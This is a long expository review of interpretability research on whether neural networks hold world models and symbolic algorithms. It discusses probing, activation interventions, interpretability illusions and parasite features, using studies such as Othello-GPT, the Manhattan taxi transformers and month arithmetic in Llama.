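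1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action has a given result never changes.
2. The agent chooses its action from its goal and what has happened so far, and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
3. The goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the best possible chance.

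We can therefore estimate from the agent's choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues call these probabilities a world model, since anyone who has them can simulate the environment.

For example, suppose a robot pushes a sticking door that opens 70 per cent of the time. We give the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times, and let it succeed in either of two ways: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. The robot must commit to one, and its actions show which. We then repeat the test with different values of *r*.

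| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |

An ideal robot switches its choice when *r* reaches 7. From this we can work out that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and a goal with more pushes would narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. In general, if *P* is the true probability, the error is at most

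√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.7, *n* is 1,001 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 80 per cent of the best possible, the error is at most about 0.023.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the third premise, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, that sometimes choose at random, or that are less general. The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals all concern the next step, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices can be perfect without revealing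 anything about the probabilities.

The theorem avoids one problem with alignment maps, because the same extraction procedure works for every agent, so nobody can tailor it to get the desired result. But recovering a model from an agent's choices shows less than finding a part of the agent that works as a model. Suppose the robot contains a table that lists an action for every goal and history. We could still ask the robot about the door and find the switch at 7. No entry contains the number 0.7, and the robot looks up each entry without consulting the others. We calculate the probability ourselves by comparing the robot's answers to several questions.

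Richens and colleagues acknowledge proving only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use". They add that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must also encode the model, since the activations produce the policy. This is true only of the activations across many runs, because on a single run the hidden state needs just enough information to choose one action. An agent much smaller than the table would need a compact way to produce all those choices, and calculating them from stored probabilities is an obvious one. The theorem therefore makes an internal model more plausible for such agents, but doesn't establish that they have one.

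### Good directions without a good map

Most networks don't come close to satisfying the theorem's third premise. They do well on inputs like those in their training data and less well on others. Their mistakes can show whether they have a coherent model of the domain.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* why legal predictions aren't enough to show that a model has a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

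Their main experiment used turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers to predict the next turn, given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and some from random walks. The one that learned from shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

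To test for a coherent map, Vafa and colleagues gave each network two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. A network that keeps track of its location should allow the same continuations after both. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Score for treating two routes to one place alike | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
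|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Replacing one turn in a hundred cut the share of valid routes produced by the network trained on shortest paths from 99 to 69 per cent. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over one another. When they added mistakes to directions from the real map at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting drawing was much closer to Manhattan, so a few random mistakes can't explain the network's strange map.

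The test with two routes depends on how probable a continuation must be to count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues set the threshold at more than 1 per cent, so a network that gives a turn 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other fails on that turn. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a test without one. The detour results don't depend on a threshold, because the network takes its most likely turn.

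A second set of experiments tests how networks learn new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² (the share of variation they account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that already used masses and distances in this way should learn the new task easily.

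The model's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

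This is good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law, but it could have used another coherent method. One such method is to fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions, as Kepler did, and use it to predict the orbit without calculating forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers learn this method when they receive long histories and their designers change how they handle coordinates. When the transformers receive only the last two positions, they learn a Newtonian model instead. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity, which are enough to calculate the next position from the force but not to fit an ellipse.

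A failed test counts against the particular model the researchers had in mind, and to a lesser extent against others, even if no one has looked inside the network. A passed test is harder to interpret, because a different algorithm might have passed too.

### Reasoning on paper

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, so it is unclear which system we are testing. A transformer can reread this text on later passes through its layers, so the text works as a reusable memory.

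Suppose a network can combine only two premises in one pass. Given that Ann is taller than Bo, Bo is taller than Cy and Cy is taller than Dee, it first writes "Ann is taller than Cy". On later passes it combines this sentence with the third premise and concludes that Ann is taller than Dee. The network can chain all three premises only by using the text it writes. Its first written conclusion is also a structured, reusable representation, as symbolic reasoning requires. We say that a Turing machine sorts a list even though its head can't do so without the tape. It seems equally reasonable to say that the reasoner here is the network with its text, as long as we don't then claim to have found the whole reasoner in the network's hidden states.

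A language model's written steps are part of its algorithm only if they affect its answer. The model could compute the answer first and then write plausible steps that make no difference to it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by changing a model's written steps, for example by inserting a mistake, and checking whether its answer changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the steps, while on others they had little effect. Larger models tended to depend on them less. We therefore can't assume that a model followed the steps it wrote, even if they are valid and the answer is right. When the steps do affect the answer, we still don't know how the network produces each one.

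### A board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can also look for a world model directly, by training a probe to read the state of the domain from the network's hidden states. The best-known case involves Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

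In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no board or rules. It learned to predict the next move, and its predictions were illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's predictions were illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time on test games that included that opening.

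They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which multiply the activations by weights and add up the products, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so most of the probe's success came from something Othello-GPT had learned.

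Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a non-linear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, rather than by colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for "black", "white" and "empty".

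The two descriptions contain the same information if we know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. To work out its colour, a probe has to check whether two values agree, much as in the same-or-different task, and no weighted sum of the two values can do this. The non-linear probe could make the comparison itself. Its success showed that the hidden states held the information, but was misleading about how the network stored it.

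Both teams also tested whether the network used its representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the hidden states until the probe decoded one disc as the other colour, then checked whether the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states. Errors were illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Without an intervention, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors against the altered board. Li and colleagues' non-linear method reduced this to 0.12, and Nanda and colleagues' linear method reduced it to 0.10. The non-linear method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

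*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises these findings as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its model of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Changing the network's model of the board in these late positions still changed its predictions, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

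In 2024, researchers who traced what individual neurons do found that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board with many small rules. For example, one neuron responds when someone has just played A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule applies only to those squares, and later layers correct it when it is wrong. Other neurons detect particular arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT is a collection of such rules, although they couldn't rule out a more general algorithm as well.

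Othello-GPT is still a good example of a world model, because a network can have internal states that stand for the board, and use them to predict moves, even if it reaches those states through hundreds of local rules. But the local rules make it a poor example of symbolic reasoning. A program with a general rule for trapping discs would use variables for the squares and apply the rule to any line of them, whereas the neuron for A4 is useless anywhere else on the board.

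Later tests on Othello also show how much the results depend on the training data. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on championship games. When Vafa and colleagues gave both networks two openings that led to the same board, the network trained on random games usually treated them alike, but the one trained on championship games usually didn't. Vafa and colleagues also took networks that already predicted Othello moves and trained them to draw the board. The networks often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal next moves as the right board. They had apparently learned little more about the board than they needed to predict legal moves.

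Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the original study provided. The similarity makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one network, but models can share the same features and still compute them with local rules.

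### What a probe can learn for itself

The comparison with an untrained network mattered because a powerful probe, like a complicated alignment map, can learn to give the right answers even when the network hasn't computed them. Researchers studying language encountered this problem first.

Suppose a probe is trained to predict each word's part of speech from a network's hidden states. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that the probe could simply learn that "walk" is a verb. It would then usually be right without using anything the network had computed about the word's role in the sentence.

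In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) propose a way to measure this. They assign every word a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adjective, and each word keeps its label wherever it appears. They then train a second probe of the same kind to predict these labels. The network can't contain any information about them, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

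Suppose one probe scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 92 per cent on the random ones, while a simpler probe scores 96 and 70. The first is slightly more accurate, but it could have got most of its score by memorising words. The simpler probe's selectivity is 26 points, compared with 5 for the first, so its accuracy is better evidence about the network. In practice, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

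*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The ideal system for the control task would memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for words it hadn't seen. How well a probe does this may not fairly measure how much it could contribute to the real task.

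A probe can also have high selectivity when it calculates the property itself. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the network's representation genuinely encodes the property, but a control task measures how much a probe can memorise, not what it can calculate. Suppose a network for the same-or-different task stores its four objects at some layer and hasn't compared them yet. A small non-linear probe could learn to compare x1 with x3, even if it were too small to memorise random labels for millions of inputs. It would have high accuracy and high selectivity, although the probe did the whole comparison.

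Nanda and colleagues' result is more convincing than a non-linear probe's would be on its own, because a linear probe can compute less itself. Their probe can only take a weighted sum of activations, so if it can read that a disc is "mine", a later layer can easily read this too. The result doesn't show that any later layer does so. In the small network discussed earlier, a probe could read x2 perfectly from the unused unit, even though x2 has no effect on the output.

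The taxi networks show the same gap in trained systems. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the network trained on shortest routes 91 per cent of the time, but the network hardly ever treated two routes to the same intersection alike. Vafa and colleagues add that many descriptions of a domain may be readable from the same hidden states, and probing can't show which one the network uses. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this question separately from how much a probe can learn.

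Decoding can therefore show that a hidden state carries information about a property, which is the first of Harding's conditions for representation. If the probe is simple and performs much worse on an untrained network, decoding can also show that training made the information easy to read. It can't show that the network uses the information, which is another of Harding's conditions, or that the network's parts affect one another as an algorithm's steps do. In the Othello studies, the evidence that the network used the information came from changing its hidden states and observing its next predictions.

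## Evidence from changing internal states

Decoding a hidden state shows what information it carries. To test whether the network uses that information, researchers can change the state, rerun the later layers, and compare the new answer with the original.

Researchers can replace part of a hidden state with its value from another input, push the state in a chosen direction, or remove part of it. Replacement tests whether changing the state is enough to change the answer, while removal tests whether the network needs that part of the state to answer correctly. Replacing part of a state can change the answer even if the network can still answer correctly without that part.

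### A rule for any three words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the language model Llama3-70B problems that each followed one of two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule it repeats the second. Each problem contained two complete examples and a third for the model to finish. The words were random, so their meanings and usual pairings were no help. The model got 95 per cent of the problems right.

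They proposed that it does so in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads (the separate attention components within a layer):

1. In early layers, heads compare the words in each complete example and label the third word A or B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
2. In middle layers, heads use the labels from the examples to predict whether the missing word will be an A or a B.
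3. In late layers, heads look up which word in the unfinished example has that label.

Researchers tested for the labels by copying activations between prompts in which the same word had different labels. The table illustrates this with one complete example instead of two.

| | Complete example | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | cat, pen, cat | sky, jar | sky |
| Source | pen, cat, cat | jar, sky | sky |
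| Base with the source's label for the third word | cat, pen, cat | sky, jar | jar |

Both complete examples end in "cat", and the correct answer to both prompts is "sky". If the copied activations held only the word "cat", or only the answer, copying them would change nothing. If they hold the label B, the model should follow the ABB rule and answer "jar" instead.

The copied activations pushed the model towards this third answer where the proposal predicts. The effect was concentrated at the last word of each complete example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. A second kind of swap kept the rule but exchanged the two words in the unfinished example, and its effect came from late layers. In these experiments, changing only the label had a different effect from changing only the word, which bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that symbols combined in a network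 can't have effects of their own.

Yang and colleagues measured each effect as a shift in the model's preference between two words, averaged over 20 prompts the model had answered correctly. They also found that, in the early-layer heads, the third word attended mostly to the first word under ABA and to the second under ABB, as expected if these heads detect which word the third one repeats.

The heads that mattered in the middle stage were mostly different from induction heads, a known and simpler mechanism that could have explained this stage. Induction heads, which many language models have, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. The correlation between the heads' induction scores and their scores for importance in the middle stage was only 0.13.

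Yang and colleagues then removed heads from each group, starting with the most influential. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three groups. For comparison, they removed the heads with the smallest effects from the same layers, and had to remove almost all of them to have the same effect. Removing heads at random would have been a stricter control, since the heads with the smallest effects are the ones whose removal should matter least.

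The labels aren't perfectly abstract. The early and middle heads produced similar activations for the same label regardless of the word, but these kept some trace of the word. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the model probably approximates the three-stage algorithm. The team later tested 13 models from four families, adding letter-string and verbal analogies to the original task. They found the same mechanisms in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, but the results for GPT-2 were less clear.

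Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families as the number of examples changed, and found further evidence that the middle stage holds a general rule. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one. A prompt with no examples doesn't indicate which rule to follow, so the copied activations must have supplied it. Activations from the middle stage also worked when the two prompts had no words in common.

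These models seem to meet two of the requirements for symbolic reasoning. They have variables that arbitrary words can fill, and they choose an answer based on the form of the examples. The task doesn't test whether they can use a conclusion as a new premise. Each stage uses the result of the one before, but a fixed sequence of three steps is much less than being able to chain a rule as many times as a problem requires.

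### Right answers without the labels

A network can do well on this task without learning general labels. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems with one complete example. They averaged the hidden states at the third word over many ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB prompts made from the same words. Then, on new prompts, they subtracted the average for the prompt's own rule from the hidden state and added the average for the other rule. The flip rate is the share of these prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

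When the training set was varied enough, the flip rate reached 100 per cent. In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to the A role and others to the B role during training. A network can then classify the third word as an A from the word itself, without comparing it to anything. Accuracy on new problems of the same kind stayed almost perfect, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent when no words were restricted to nearly zero when all were.

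Reversing the roles at test time can expose this shortcut. When the vocabulary had only 100 words and every word had kept one role in training, the networks failed on the reversed problems. Networks with larger vocabularies still solved them. Vocabulary size also mattered when no words were restricted to one role. With 100 words and two rules, the networks solved new problems, but their flip rate was only 5 per cent when they first became accurate. Training on ten rules instead of two raised it to 95 per cent.

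A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network has no general rule, because adding and subtracting averages might miss a rule stored in a more complicated form. A high flip rate doesn't show how a network applies its rule. Li and Webb got a flip rate of 100 per cent from networks with no attention at all, and they don't know how those networks do the task. Their transformers had heads that assigned the labels, but lacked the two later stages found in large models. These transformers kept the two unfinished words in separate parts of the hidden state, and their layers gradually rotated the right one into the position from which the network reads its output. All of these networks have a state that represents the rule, but they don't all use the same algorithm to apply it.

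### Adding six to August

The second strong case concerns questions such as "what month is six months after August?" A model could answer by moving six places round a circle of twelve months, or by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The two algorithms always give the same answer. Earlier research found that language models arrange the months in a circle in their hidden states, which seems to favour the first algorithm.

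*Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that Llama-3.1-8B uses the second. The study used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, swapping either input changed the answer as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after it, swaps of the starting month succeeded less often, by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the result succeeded almost every time. This suggests that the layer combines the two inputs. Questions about weekdays and hours gave very similar results. The circle of months didn't appear at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the inputs, until layers 22 to 25.

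The researchers then copied states between different tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers such questions normally.

Copying in the other direction distinguishes the two algorithms more sharply. Two questions may both have the answer March, one with a total of 3 and the other with a total of 15. On a circle of months, these totals are the same place. But when the researchers copied the results into an ordinary sum, the model answered 3 for one question and 15 for the other. It gave the predicted total more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, and it never answered with a month. Even on questions where the model had named the wrong month, such as twenty months after October, the copied state produced the correct total (30 in this case) in 63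 per cent of interventions. Many of its mistakes therefore seem to come from converting the total to a month.

The model represents a total by its position on several circles, with lengths of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 is at position 0 on the circle of length 2, position 4 on the circles of length 5 and 10, and position 14 on the longer ones. The researchers trained probes only on ordinary sums to find these circles. They then used the probes to set a new total in questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the model's answers changed accordingly. However, they had to make the positions on the circles ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

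Experiments that disable neurons support the same account. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's feed-forward part, write to the part of the hidden state that holds the total. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the feed-forward part to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 track whether the total is odd or even, and without them the model became more likely to give a neighbouring number.

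The model reuses a general procedure with two variables in several domains. The procedure produces an intermediate value, which a later step converts into an answer. It works on quantities, not statements, so it is more like a calculator than a system that derives conclusions from premises. The study covers one model and only questions about moving forward in time, and it doesn't explain how the model turns a value such as 14 into February.

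### Interpretability illusions

Interventions can also mislead, because a search may find a direction that controls the network's output only because the experimenter's change activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a case of this in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. Sutter and colleagues summarise the argument in *Parasite Features*.

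Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the input has some property and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, though the network's answer would change if it became positive. The property therefore doesn't affect the answer in ordinary runs.

Suppose a search suggests that the network stores the property along the diagonal between the two numbers. An experimenter rotates both hidden states by 45 degrees, copies the coordinate along the diagonal from the source to the base, and rotates back.

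| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 0 |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 |

The second number is now 1, so the answer changes, just as it would if the network used the property. But the experimenter produced this change from a difference that the network itself does not use.

Makelov and colleagues argued that such interventions are unfaithful to the network because they exploit a part of the hidden state that has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly in such a region. For example, suppose an earlier layer stores a property in two numbers, moving them together from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and later layers read only the second. The diagonal is still the right direction to intervene on, even though changing the first number has no effect, because swapping the value along the diagonal changes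 both numbers as the network itself does when the property changes.

The reply is right that an intervention isn't discredited just because it uses a part of the state that later layers ignore. In the illusion, the part that later layers read never changes with the property in ordinary runs, whereas in the other example it does. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to examine how the network's states vary without any intervention, as well as how the output responds to one.

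### Joining two unrelated directions

Sutter and colleagues show that the problem is wider. In a parasite feature, one direction in the hidden state separates the inputs into two groups, and an unrelated direction affects the output. The network may use both directions, but for different purposes. An alignment map combines them, so moving a state from one group to the other also changes the output.

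They demonstrated this with an invented grammar rule that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. The rule requires "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1b has learned ordinary English, so it shouldn't contain a variable that makes a verb's number depend on gender.

A linear map can create one anyway, as in this small example. Suppose sentences about men have a value of about −1 on one direction and sentences about women have a value of about 1. A second direction controls the verb, which is singular when the value on that direction is below −1 and plural when it is above 1. Every subject is a single person, so every sentence has a value of −2 on the second direction. A swap has to raise this value by more than 3 to give a sentence about a man a plural verb.

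A linear map can read the difference in gender, which is 2, double it, and add the resulting 4 to the value that controls the verb. That value rises from −2 to 2, and the verb becomes plural. In a swap between two sentences about men, the difference is almost zero, so the verb stays singular. A rotation can't make the verb plural this way because it has to read and write along the same direction and can't magnify the difference. With these numbers, it could raise the verb value by only about 1.

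Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the following condition holds:

gap / spread > (largest steering value + steering threshold) / separation

Here, the separation is the smallest difference between the groups on the first direction, and the spread is the largest difference within a group. The gap is the smallest distance between any input's steering value and the nearer threshold. In the example, the right-hand side is (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5, and the gap is 1, so the condition holds if no two sentences in the same group differ by more than about 0.66 on the first direction. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

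In the experiment on Pythia-1b, rotations alone had some effect on the verb but couldn't align the invented rule consistently. Sutter and colleagues then added an adjustable linear step that acted on only two of the rotated coordinates. This small increase in flexibility was enough for gender to strongly control the verb.

To see how the map worked, the researchers moved the hidden state to points across the plane formed by those two coordinates and recorded the output at each point. The sentences about men were separated from those about women along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. When the researchers did the same for the real rule that "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are", each group of sentences already lay in the region that produces its own verb.

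The invented rule wouldn't fool anyone, because it fails even without an intervention. Pythia-1b handles number agreement well, so it should continue a sentence about one woman with "is". The danger is that the same construction could support an algorithm that researchers find plausible.

### Carrying the one

The second case in *Parasite Features* is of this kind. People usually add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing down 1 and carrying 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B has an internal variable for whether to carry. If so, copying the variable's value from "18 plus 11", where there is nothing to carry, into "27 plus 64" should make the model answer 81 instead of 91.

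Rotations had failed to find the carry variable, although the model gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map succeeded. A researcher might have concluded that the variable exists but that rotations are too simple to find it.

Sutter and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of map to make a change in the carry variable raise or lower the answer by 1, then by 2, and so on up to 9, which no sensible method of addition does. Each map worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Since this kind of map can make the carry variable change the answer by any of these amounts, its success with 10 is very little evidence that the model carries.

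Sutter and colleagues also removed the two-dimensional part of the hidden state that the map had found. The model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent normally and an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed random two-dimensional parts. The small drop is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the part the map found, but it isn't proof, because networks can compensate for removed parts. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the model might still store a carry variable in a non-linear form.

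*Arithmetic in the Wild*, which studied the same model, suggests another possibility. If Llama-3.1-8B adds by combining positions on circles, it may have no separate step for carrying. The false carry variable was most effective at layer 20, two layers after the one that seems to compute the total. A map at that layer might therefore be shifting a finished total, which would explain why it can shift it by any amount. This remains a guess, because the two studies worded their addition problems differently.

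### Checking an intervention

These failures are a reason to use several checks, because a false alignment can pass any one of them. In Llama, removing the 28 neurons ruined the model's addition, but removing the supposed carry variable made almost no difference. Even a large drop in accuracy isn't conclusive, because setting neurons to zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and that alone could make its answers worse. It therefore helps to know that the model still worked after the researchers removed the rest of the neurons in that part of the layer.

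Replacement can also create unfamiliar states. In the illusion, both coordinates came from real runs, but no input produces them together. Researchers therefore need to compare the whole hidden state after a swap with states from ordinary runs. This comparison detects the illusion but may miss a parasite feature. For example, if a swap pushes the network towards a plural verb in a sentence about one man, the resulting state may look much like the state for a sentence about several men.

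A control algorithm addresses this more directly. Researchers choose an algorithm that the network almost certainly doesn't implement and search for it with the same kind of map. If the search succeeds, the map is so flexible that finding the hypothesized algorithm is only weak evidence that the network implements it. Hewitt and Liang's random labels serve the same purpose for probes. A map might fail on a very different control simply because that control is harder to fit, so the control has to resemble the hypothesis closely, as adding 3 instead of 10 does.

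Testing on new names exposed the false alignment in the untrained Pythia model, but a parasite feature can pass a test on new words. Sutter and colleagues built one in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant". Their map made the model's sentiment label depend on whether the subject was entertainment or food. They trained the map on one set of nouns and adjectives and tested it on another. Swapping the two kinds of subject in the test set still made the intended label about 37 times more probable relative to the other label. The map worked for "concert" and "banquet" because the model already separates entertainment from food, whatever the word.

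Li and Webb's reversed roles are a better test, because a network that has only learned which words are As will get them wrong.

### Predicting when a model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence that located variables help researchers predict a model's behaviour. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five kinds of task, including the ones about price ranges and who receives an object, and altered each in two ways that made the model less accurate.

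Their most successful method checks whether the model has computed the right intermediate value. For the task with names, the value is whether the giver is the person named first or second:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and record the part of its hidden state that holds this value.
2. Copy that part into the model's runs on several other sentences, all of which it normally answers correctly.
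3. Check whether the model now gives the answers that the algorithm predicts for this value. The more often it does, the more likely it is that the model answered the new sentence correctly.

Each method's score is how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With names in another language, this method scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence in its answers. With prices in lira, the scores were 0.856 and 0.631. The method did best on eight of the ten altered tasks, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. On longer prompts in a task about following instructions, however, one measure of the model's confidence scored 0.93 and the method scored 0.86.

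This is good evidence that at least some located variables are more than products of a flexible search. The researchers found them using the original tasks, and the variables still helped predict the model's success when the wording, language or currency changed. There is no obvious reason why a direction that the model doesn't use would remain predictive across these changes. But the method predicts only whether an answer will be right, so it doesn't show that the algorithm could be used to predict which mistake the model will make.

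Huang and colleagues also found that, on the original tasks, variables with higher interchange intervention accuracy were generally better predictors, but this relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 100 per cent. Some states in early layers had strong effects when swapped but were poor predictors on the altered tasks. The researchers think the model computes these states easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A variable that the model uses may therefore be only the first step of an algorithm that goes wrong later, so a researcher looking for the error has to follow the remaining steps.

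## Evidence from networks whose algorithm has been worked out or built in

In a small network, researchers can sometimes follow every step from the input to the answer. These cases come closest to meeting the mechanistic condition, because researchers can identify the network's parts, what each one does and how they work together.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*). Each tree has 16 numbered nodes and 15 arrows between them. Every node except the root has one parent, and no node has more than two children. The input lists the arrows, the root and a goal, which is always a node without children. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

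The network has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole correct path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones. It can't have memorised these answers, because the paper's formula gives about 2 × 10^20 possible trees.

To write the first node after the root, the network must determine which branch leads to the goal in a single pass through its layers. Working down from the root would mean trying both branches. The network instead works up from the goal, which involves no choices because each node has only one parent. Suppose the arrows are R→A, R→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→F, and the goal is E.

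| Layer | What the attention head does | Nodes held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joins the two ends of each arrow and copies the goal to the last position | E |
| 2 | Finds the arrow that ends at E and copies its start | E, C |
| 3 | Finds the arrow that ends at C and copies its start | E, C, A |

A is a child of the root, so the network outputs A. The first layer joins the arrows, which leaves five layers for climbing, so this method covers at most five steps.

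For longer paths, the same heads also climb from other nodes at the same time and store the results at input positions the network no longer needs, such as that of a comma. If the last position holds B→C→G and a spare position holds A→E→B, a later layer can join them into a path from A to G.

The last two layers also contain a fallback rule, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. When the goal is more than one step away, the next node must have children, so this rule sometimes leaves only one candidate. If both children have children, the network's choice between them is a guess. This is less common when the path is long, because few nodes are left for side branches.

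### Testing the account

After layer 1, a linear probe could read both ends of an arrow perfectly from the position of its end node, but before layer 1 it hardly ever could. To test whether the network climbs the tree from the goal, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output on one tree with the same head's output on another. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three steps above the goal, its outputs should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place. On paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance after such swaps.

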